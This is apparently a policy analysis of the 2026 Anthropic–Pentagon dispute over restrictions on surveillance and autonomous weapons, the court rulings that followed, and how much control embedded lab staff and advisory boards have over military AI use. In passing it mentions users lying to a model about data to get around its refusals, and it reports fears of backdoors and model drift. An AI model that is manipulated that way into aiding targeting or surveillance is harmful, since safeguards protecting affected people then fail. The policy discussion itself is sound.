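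Better technical controls would have let Anthropic find out what Claude had done, which matters for correcting errors and for public accountability, but they probably would not have prevented the strike. Asking for help with a target that a human would later approve did not violate either of Anthropic's two restrictions, so a classifier designed to enforce them would not have been meant to block the request. To stop the strike, Anthropic would have needed either a stricter limit on targeting or someone who could see that the data was out of date.

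## What happened when Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions?

A lab that cannot see or stop a particular use of its model can still refuse to supply the model on the customer's terms. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and the Pentagon responded with penalties that went well beyond ending a contract. Two federal courts have since reviewed those penalties and disagree about why the Pentagon imposed them.

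### The negotiations

Anthropic and the Pentagon were on good terms when the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. A Pentagon security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Northern District of California's August ruling in the company's favor. The agency granted the clearance even though Claude's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

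The dispute began in the fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

In emails to Emil Michael, Amodei defended the two restrictions differently. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection would weaken as models improved. On mass surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws don't address, and more capable models make that problem worse. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

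Amodei presented both limits as technical advice. He wrote on January 15 that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise. But Anthropic also argued that dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The Pentagon could test and perhaps disprove a claim about reliability, but not a founding purpose, so there was probably less room for compromise than the emails suggested.

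Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits. If the Pentagon had taken that offer, the dispute would have ended like many other failed contract talks.

### The question about Venezuela

The January 3 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro reportedly involved Claude. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir about it, and that question became one of the Pentagon's main reasons for distrusting Anthropic.

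Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the appeals court's ruling. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Neither side disputes that before the Pentagon imposed any penalties, Amodei told it that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

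Michael's complaint has a weakness, since he wrote in the same memo that Anthropic's terms "clearly permitted" the use. He also did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. The federal court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, law or morality, or something else.

The Pentagon's reaction is still understandable. If a supplier's executive questions one operation, the officers planning the next one may wonder whether the supplier will object to that too. But asking the integrator was one of the few ways Anthropic could find out how the Pentagon used Claude. A lab in this position has a difficult choice, because the customer can see even a question as the start of an attempt to interfere.

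### The ultimatum and the refusal

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not describe Anthropic's models as unsafe or insecure.

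Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private companies for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

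These threats rest on opposite assumptions, because the government should not force a company to keep supplying products that endanger national security. The contradiction is evidence that Hegseth did not yet regard Claude itself as dangerous, though it does not prove bad faith, since negotiators sometimes threaten whatever might work. The second threat also matters for any lab that treats refusal as its last resort, because a lab can only refuse to sell if the government lets it.

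Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that the technology could not handle some uses safely and reliably.

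### The penalties

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

Hegseth posted his own order just over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. This would have prevented a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertising. He also wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In court, Anthropic argued that requiring it to supply Claude contradicted banning other contractors from using it, according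 to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of US litigation.

Civilian agencies that had not been part of the talks about surveillance and weapons obeyed quickly. The Treasury Department ended its use of Anthropic's products, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

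The legal paperwork followed the announcements. Michael completed a four-page risk memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. The determination relied on both Section 3252, which covers the military's sensitive information systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal agencies more generally. The case later reached two courts because the determination relied on two laws.

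The talks continued even then. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's designation letter the same day. The email suggests that the Pentagon might have accepted some version of the limits, though it is unclear which. It is also hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic two days earlier as an "unacceptable national security threat".

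### The Pentagon's case

Michael wrote that the risk began as a potentially manageable business and technical disagreement, grew when Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, and grew again when the company supposedly asked for an approval role in operations. He also accused Anthropic of using the talks for public relations, becoming "increasingly hostile" through the press, and questioning a permitted use during active operations.

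Besides the claim about mid-mission control, which the government later abandoned, Michael argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He said the Pentagon would be left with a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The Pentagon had a better argument about predictability. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", principles about matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. A commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will do its job, and nobody can list in advance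 every request that such principles might lead a model to decline.

The Pentagon could test each new model, but no test covers every situation in a war. In untested situations, it would have to trust the company that trained the model. If that company openly disagreed with some lawful uses, the Pentagon had reason to worry about which uses the company would restrict next, even if every restriction so far had been reasonable.

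The other objection, made by both Hegseth and Trump, was that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, not technology executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

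These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, but they don't explain why the Treasury Department should stop using Claude, or why defense contractors should stop using it for non-military work. The government also conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so distrust of Anthropic was the only remaining reason specific to the company. The two courts disagreed about where that distrust came from.

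### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the penalties on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation are not protected. Lin rejected this because a negotiation can raise questions of great public importance. The government did not contest the second requirement.

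Lin inferred the officials' motive mainly from what they had written. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo repeatedly cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. The government announced the penalties on social media the day after Amodei's statement, before making the findings the law required. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

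The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that it had not proved this, for two main reasons. First, Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and never called the company untrustworthy. Second, the government argued in its own filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If that was the concern, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed it, so the refusal could not fully explain the penalties.

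Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Amodei rejected the contract term and criticized it in the same public statement, so the timing alone doesn't show which provoked the response. Lin interpreted Trump's accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon as a complaint about public pressure, but in the full sentence, Trump accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service, which sounds more like a complaint about the contract. The memo's emphasis on hostile press coverage is better evidence, because it was part of the official justification and Michael presented the coverage as a reason the risk had grown.

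Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before it acted, and that the company did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. She rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority.

The judge's decision did not restore Anthropic's contract. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and her March order expressly did not require it to use Claude. The ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for speaking but gave it no say over what the Pentagon did with AI.

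### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive authority to review exclusions under the 2018 law. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of the order. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

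Anthropic argued in its main brief that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems" but merely disagreed with two narrow restrictions, according to MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026). At the May 19 hearing, Katsas and Rao were unconvinced and suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the company might be enough to justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

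On September 25, the court upheld the exclusion two to one. Katsas's majority opinion depends on the definition in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use.

The majority gave these words their broadest ordinary meanings. It read "manipulate" as to skillfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On that reading, a lab manipulates its model whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not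 why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the opinion.

Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the company influences Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The argument is sound, because a military that never updates its models will soon have worse ones than its rivals, and each update brings whatever behavior the developer has trained into it. But the argument applies equally to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic differed from them because it had refused a contract term and might act on its objections.

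The law also requires the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Excluding Claude from particular systems might have been one such measure. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. Lin had complained that nothing before her, including Michael's memo, addressed what alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

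The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a term it considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. That answers only part of Lin's finding, because she had focused more on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute than on its general views about regulation.

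### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". She argued that the word should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She concluded from those words and the law's legislative history that Congress was concerned about "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deceptive means. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

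She also warned that whichever lab replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation, because under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction is certain to "manipulate" its product.

The text gives each side some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item in the list, which suggests that the others may not require malice. It also wrote "any person" in 2018, while the older Section 3252 uses "an adversary". But the majority's definitions cover much normal business. A company whose software stops working when a license expires also controls its product so as to deny its use, and it is hard to believe Congress meant to treat that as a supply chain threat. The law's other requirements, such as the finding that an exclusion is necessary for national security, would prevent many absurd results only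 if judges examined them closely, and the majority in this case deferred heavily to the Pentagon.

### How the rulings fit together

The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the courts interpreted different definitions. The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts do disagree about motive and procedure.

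| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply-chain act |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether Anthropic met the definition | No | Yes; its motives did not matter |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
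| Lack of advance notice | A violation of due process | Lawful because of urgency, and any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation and the wider bans set aside | Exclusion from Pentagon systems upheld |

As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it cannot use Hegseth's February order to stop a defense contractor from buying Claude for unrelated business.

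The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives other labs an awkward incentive to publish their objections without building them into contracts and models. Both courts recognize a lab's right to publish objections, but a lab that also writes them into a contract and trains its model accordingly may meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. By this logic, OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon, which includes real-time classifiers, fits the definition at least as well as Anthropic's did. OpenAI is safer mainly because it accepted "all lawful purposes" and because the Pentagon doesn't want to exclude it, though either could change.

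The ruling may also discourage speech, even though the majority said it was not about speech. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. That would be rational, since a company in a contract dispute can't be sure that a court will separate its public criticism from its bargaining position.

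On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. A rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

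### Claude stayed in service

The refusal did not quickly end the military's use of Claude. The military reportedly used Claude in the war in Iran, which began two days after Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms.

This was consistent with Anthropic's position and with Amodei's promise of support during the transition, but it means Anthropic did not withdraw when it refused to drop the restrictions.

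The government removed Claude unevenly. Lin's March 26 order blocked the wider bans, and the administration then let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, a National Review opinion article. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. News reports cited in the Northern District of California ruling indicated that the National Security Agency began deploying it around that time. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while others were removing the old ones. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work so closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

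The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September. By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Outsiders cannot check this on classified networks, but if it is accurate, the full removal took about seven months from Trump's order.

Installing and approving new models is slow, which gave Anthropic some leverage in the short run. Finding a willing replacement took much less time. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's decision to cut ties with Anthropic, and Google followed in April. Anthropic had little leverage in the long run, because other labs could supply good enough models and were willing to accept the clause.

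### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". These were a litigant's estimates of its losses if every penalty took effect, and Lin's order prevented much of that.

Anthropic suffered some damage before the order. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to surveillance or weapons.

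The dispute also hurt other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts, had frozen partnerships and might have to rebuild products that contained Claude. These disruptions matter for the next dispute because integrators that remember them may prefer a lab that is less likely to refuse.

Anthropic's business with civilian agencies recovered better. GSA removed the company's models from its government AI service in February but expanded its discount deal with the company in October. Anthropic could probably afford to lose its Pentagon agreement, but a smaller lab that depended on government contracts might not survive the same treatment, and would have to consider that before refusing anything.

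### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic achieved its most basic aim of not agreeing to uses it considered wrong. It never signed a clause permitting mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon can no longer count on new versions of Claude for either. Its refusal has moral value for the company and its employees even if the Pentagon uses another lab's model instead.

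The refusal caused the Pentagon some delay and inconvenience, because it had to replace a model it had built into important systems. But the refusal probably did not prevent any particular use. Claude remained available during most of the transition, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon postponed a surveillance or weapons program because of the dispute.

The refusal has so far produced legal precedent that hurts labs more than it helps them. Lin's ruling helps companies that the government punishes for criticism. But every challenge to an exclusion under the 2018 law must go to the D.C. Circuit. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court reverses the September decision, the next lab to refuse a contract term will start from a weaker position than Anthropic did, because the government can lawfully impose more than the loss of a contract.

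Anthropic's refusal did not limit the government, which had other suppliers. The outcome might have been different if OpenAI and Google had also rejected the clause. Some of their employees filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic, but both companies agreed to the clause.

Anthropic's refusal may still have affected OpenAI's contract. It drew attention to the wording of that agreement, and within days of the public backlash OpenAI had added its ban on deliberately tracking Americans with commercially bought data. OpenAI might have improved the clause anyway, and the Pentagon might not have planned any such tracking. But the amendment is the clearest written restriction to emerge from the dispute. The Pentagon accepted it from OpenAI, which had agreed to "all lawful purposes", days after punishing Anthropic for refusing that term.

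## Does having staff inside a deployment give a lab a say?

In its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI promised that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work on the deployment, and it presents them as one of the protections for its red lines. Unlike a filter, they can, for example, ask an analyst what a request is for. But engineers, researchers and outside advisers can only inform and persuade unless a contract gives them more power. A right to approve particular uses would let a lab decide whether they go ahead, but the Pentagon cited Anthropic's alleged demand for such a right as a reason to distrust the company.

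### Engineers and researchers with clearances

OpenAI says its "forward-deployed" engineers will help the government. Such engineers work alongside a customer, connecting the supplier's software to the customer's data and fixing what breaks. The Pentagon wants this help. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said its 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would let it use the companies' "technology and talent".

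Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the four labs' contracts commit them to building prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told him that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks has a heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the Pentagon blacked out the text beneath it, according to Biddle.

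Engineers in this position can have a lot of influence over a system. For example, they may help decide which records the model can search or whether it warns users when an answer is uncertain. But their job is to make the model work for the customer, and OpenAI has published nothing that gives them the authority to stop a particular use. They answer to OpenAI, while the government controls their clearances and access to its networks.

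The safety researchers' role is less clear. Before the deal, OpenAI wanted cleared researchers who could track how the Pentagon used its technology, according to a source in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). In its later announcement, OpenAI said only that researchers will be "in the loop" and will help improve the system over time. The phrase usually means taking part in a decision before it takes effect, which a small team couldn't do for every query. The researchers might instead review a sample of queries, see only those that OpenAI's classifiers flag, or receive a monthly summary. OpenAI would learn very different things about what the Pentagon was doing from each arrangement.

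The contract clauses OpenAI has published don't mention the researchers, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon must give the researchers access. Days after the deal, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national-security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The two sides had three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms.

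With enough access, researchers could find out things a classifier can't detect from a prompt, such as where the data came from and who approves the targets. They might also catch users who lie to the model about the data. Amodei described such lying in his leaked memo as an easy way around refusals, according to The Decoder. To do this work reliably, researchers would need the right to question Pentagon staff and see their records, and OpenAI has not announced such a right.

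Labs also advise the Pentagon on future models. Under the 2025 contracts, companies were scheduled to predict those models' dangers in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to The Intercept. The contracts describe labs as having advanced skill at such forecasts, a claim that Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls dubious. The exercises could make officials more cautious about a new model. But they also let companies describe the risks of their own products, and they don't involve reviewing how the Pentagon uses current models.

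### Advisers, councils and commissions

On March 2, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of leaders from AI labs, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. The group would discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. There is no readily available public record of a meeting, a list of members or a recommendation. OpenAI described the group as a forum for dialogue and didn't mention any power to make decisions. It might still help labs learn what the Pentagon wants from all of them, which is hard to discover in separate negotiations.

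Anthropic created a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. Its 11 founding members included two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense. Their tasks were to identify "high-impact applications", deepen Anthropic's partnerships with government and support industry standards (Anthropic, 2025). The announcement does not mention a veto over contracts or access to information about how agencies use Claude.

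Former officials can tell a lab how the Pentagon will probably react to a clause, and they may know whom to call when talks go badly. The council already existed when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began, and it did not prevent the supply-chain-risk designation. But its advice is not public, and Anthropic may have ignored good advice, or followed it and avoided a worse outcome. One member, Richard Fontaine, has more formal power as a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of Anthropic's board. That gives him some influence over what the lab agrees to, but none over what a customer does afterwards.

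Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In November 2026, the company hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier, to advise its public and private partners on using AI to modernize national security. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, sees the hire as part of an effort to strengthen OpenAI's relationship and business with government (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Driscoll probably has better access to senior officers than an engineer does. But his job, as OpenAI describes it, is to help governments adopt AI, and OpenAI has not said that he will review how they use it.

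The US Army has gone further by making technology executives officers. In June 2025, it commissioned four as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief (Military.com, *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves*, 2025). The title of Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually do* (2025) suggests that the Army had not yet worked out their duties.

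In January 2026, Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the group had helped the Army send software developers to operational units, speed up munitions production and adapt self-driving technology for aerial and maritime robots. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports his account and the arrival of a second group in June. The Navy plans similar commissions, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

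The Army says these officers have had influence, but they have mostly used it to help the military adopt technology faster. They also serve the Army when in uniform. In 2025, Military.com reported that they would not recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon. Nearly all of its roughly two dozen sources had concerns about how the Army had introduced the program. By June 2026, an Army spokesperson had told DefenseScoop that recusal was mandatory in any matter affecting an officer's financial interests, that lawyers reviewed each task, and that the law barred the officers from choosing vendors. Miller had already said in January that Sankar could not work on AI programs in his reserve role.

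These rules sensibly protect against favoritism, but they also make a commission a poor way to defend a lab's red lines. An OpenAI executive who follows them should stay out of decisions about OpenAI's contract, including those about its limits.

### The alleged approval role

In his March 2 memo, Emil Michael accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain" but did not explain the phrase. On March 24, after Anthropic had sued, he told the court that he was referring to the December 2025 meeting. By his account, the company's leaders said at that meeting that officials would have to call in real time for an exception to a red line.

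The US District Court for the Northern District of California, which found no evidence of any broader demand, described this as an offer to permit exceptions to the usage policy. That description is compatible with Michael's. On paper, a ban with exceptions gives the Pentagon more freedom than a ban without them, because Anthropic can agree to a use that would otherwise be ruled out. But somebody at Anthropic may then have to decide in the middle of an operation.

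A ban with no exceptions is more restrictive than one that allows them, but it is easier for a commander to plan around. Suppose a warship's captain wants software to fire at dozens of crewed attack boats faster than people can approve each shot. If Anthropic's ban on this use has no exceptions, the Navy knows before the ship sails that it can't use Claude and can install something else. If the captain may call for an exception, the Navy might plan to use Claude and then learn during the attack that nobody at Anthropic is available, or that whoever answers refuses.

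Michael's phrase still overstates Anthropic's power. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model. If an officer had skipped the call, Claude would have answered anyway, unless its training led it to refuse. Anthropic would have had a right to approve exceptions but no way to know when officials failed to ask for them.

Altman told OpenAI employees at a meeting on March 3 that they "do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. He also suggested that wanting such a say may have contributed to Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon. An employee might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, he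 said, but "you don't get to weigh in on that" (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*).

His remarks make it unlikely that OpenAI's cleared staff can veto a mission. When they are "in the loop", they may watch or advise, but the Pentagon decides. OpenAI says it still runs the filters around its models, so it has not necessarily given up every control.

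A lab can approve uses without being on call during a battle. OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using its service, so it could refuse that whole group of users in advance. A lab can also approve requests one by one when there are few of them, as Microsoft did when it granted some of Israel's emergency requests for help finding hostages and denied others. For emergencies, a contract could let officers go ahead under conditions agreed beforehand and require them to notify the lab within a day. The lab couldn't stop that use, but it would learn of it and could renegotiate the conditions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a clause like this.

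### What a seat at the table can change

The best argument for placing staff inside a deployment is that they can learn about a use while the customer can still change it. Anthropic's experience after the Venezuela operation supports this. An executive had to ask Palantir whether Claude had been involved, and the Pentagon treated the question as a sign of disloyalty. If a cleared Anthropic employee had regularly asked such questions as part of the job, the Pentagon might have found this one much less alarming.

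Insiders can also correct mistaken beliefs about how reliable a model is. A commander who has seen Claude summarize a hundred reports correctly may not realize that it can miss an obvious error in the next one. Engineers who have tested the model know more about such failures, and the Pentagon says it wants their expertise.

Technical advice is hard to separate from an opinion about a mission, though. "This model is not reliable enough to choose targets" is a technical judgment, but it is also a reason not to carry out a particular plan. Anthropic described its limits as advice about how its models fail, and the Pentagon still accused it of seeking a veto. Altman also presented a limit in technical terms. Before the deal, he told staff that OpenAI would ask for a contract excluding uses that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive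 weapons, according to Axios. The Pentagon accepted cloud-only deployment. It may be more willing to take advice about where to run a model than advice that rules out a mission.

There is no public case in which a lab's embedded staff persuaded the Pentagon to abandon a use of its model. This is only weak evidence that embedded staff lack influence, because a successful objection on a classified network would probably stay secret. But the lack of public cases also means that a lab can't point to a record of success when it asks the public to trust its staff.

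### Secrecy, money and endorsement

Secrecy limits what insiders can do with what they learn. A researcher with a clearance may see a use that no journalist could discover, but can't lawfully describe it to the public or even to a colleague without the right clearance. OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify anyone who could both receive a classified report and end the agreement. US law protects some disclosures to inspectors general and Congress, but mainly those about illegality, waste or abuse. Those channels may not help when a use crosses a lab's red line but is lawful.

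Employees outside the classified work know even less. The week Google agreed to its classified deal, hundreds of its workers urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such work. They warned that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, the Miami Herald reported.

Money may also make a lab's staff less willing to object, although the Pentagon's direct payments are small for the largest labs. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about half a percent of its annualized revenue in March 2026, which The Decoder put at about $19 billion. The greater risks are losing other government business and facing penalties like Anthropic's. An engineer whose job is to keep the customer satisfied also has personal reasons to avoid a confrontation.

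Competition weakens the staff's position further. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies in May and added Oracle later the same day. Officials can more easily ignore a warning from one lab's researchers when they can take the task to another supplier. Tillipman recounts that Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that reasoning, his staff would keep their influence only while OpenAI's models were the best.

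The customer can also depend on the lab. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's account of defense leaders realizing how much they relied on Anthropic and seeing the risk of losing access. This reliance gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but also gave the Pentagon a reason to find more suppliers.

Safety staff can also make a deployment look better supervised than it is. OpenAI cites its "personnel in the loop" as extra assurance against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but doesn't say what they can see or stop. In an angry memo about companies he was in conflict with, Amodei accused Palantir of offering labs a safeguard on the assumption that they needed "something that placates" unhappy employees. That safeguard was a classifier, but safety staff carry the same risk, because employees and the public may relax once they hear that experts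 are watching.

### What happened to earlier ethics boards

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The next year, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to hold off. In 2022, a majority of the board voted against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

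The board had no veto, but it could see plans before Axon sold a product, publish its advice and resign publicly. Those powers helped it influence the company at least twice, although the first success did not last. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

Google's outside AI ethics council had no time to achieve anything. The company announced it in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of the members.

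Both boards advised a supplier about its own conduct, which is easier to influence than how a military customer uses a product it already has. Axon's advisers could also tell reporters which project they resigned over. A researcher with a security clearance who left OpenAI over a classified use could announce the resignation, but probably not the reason for it.

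## What do statements and safety papers achieve indirectly?

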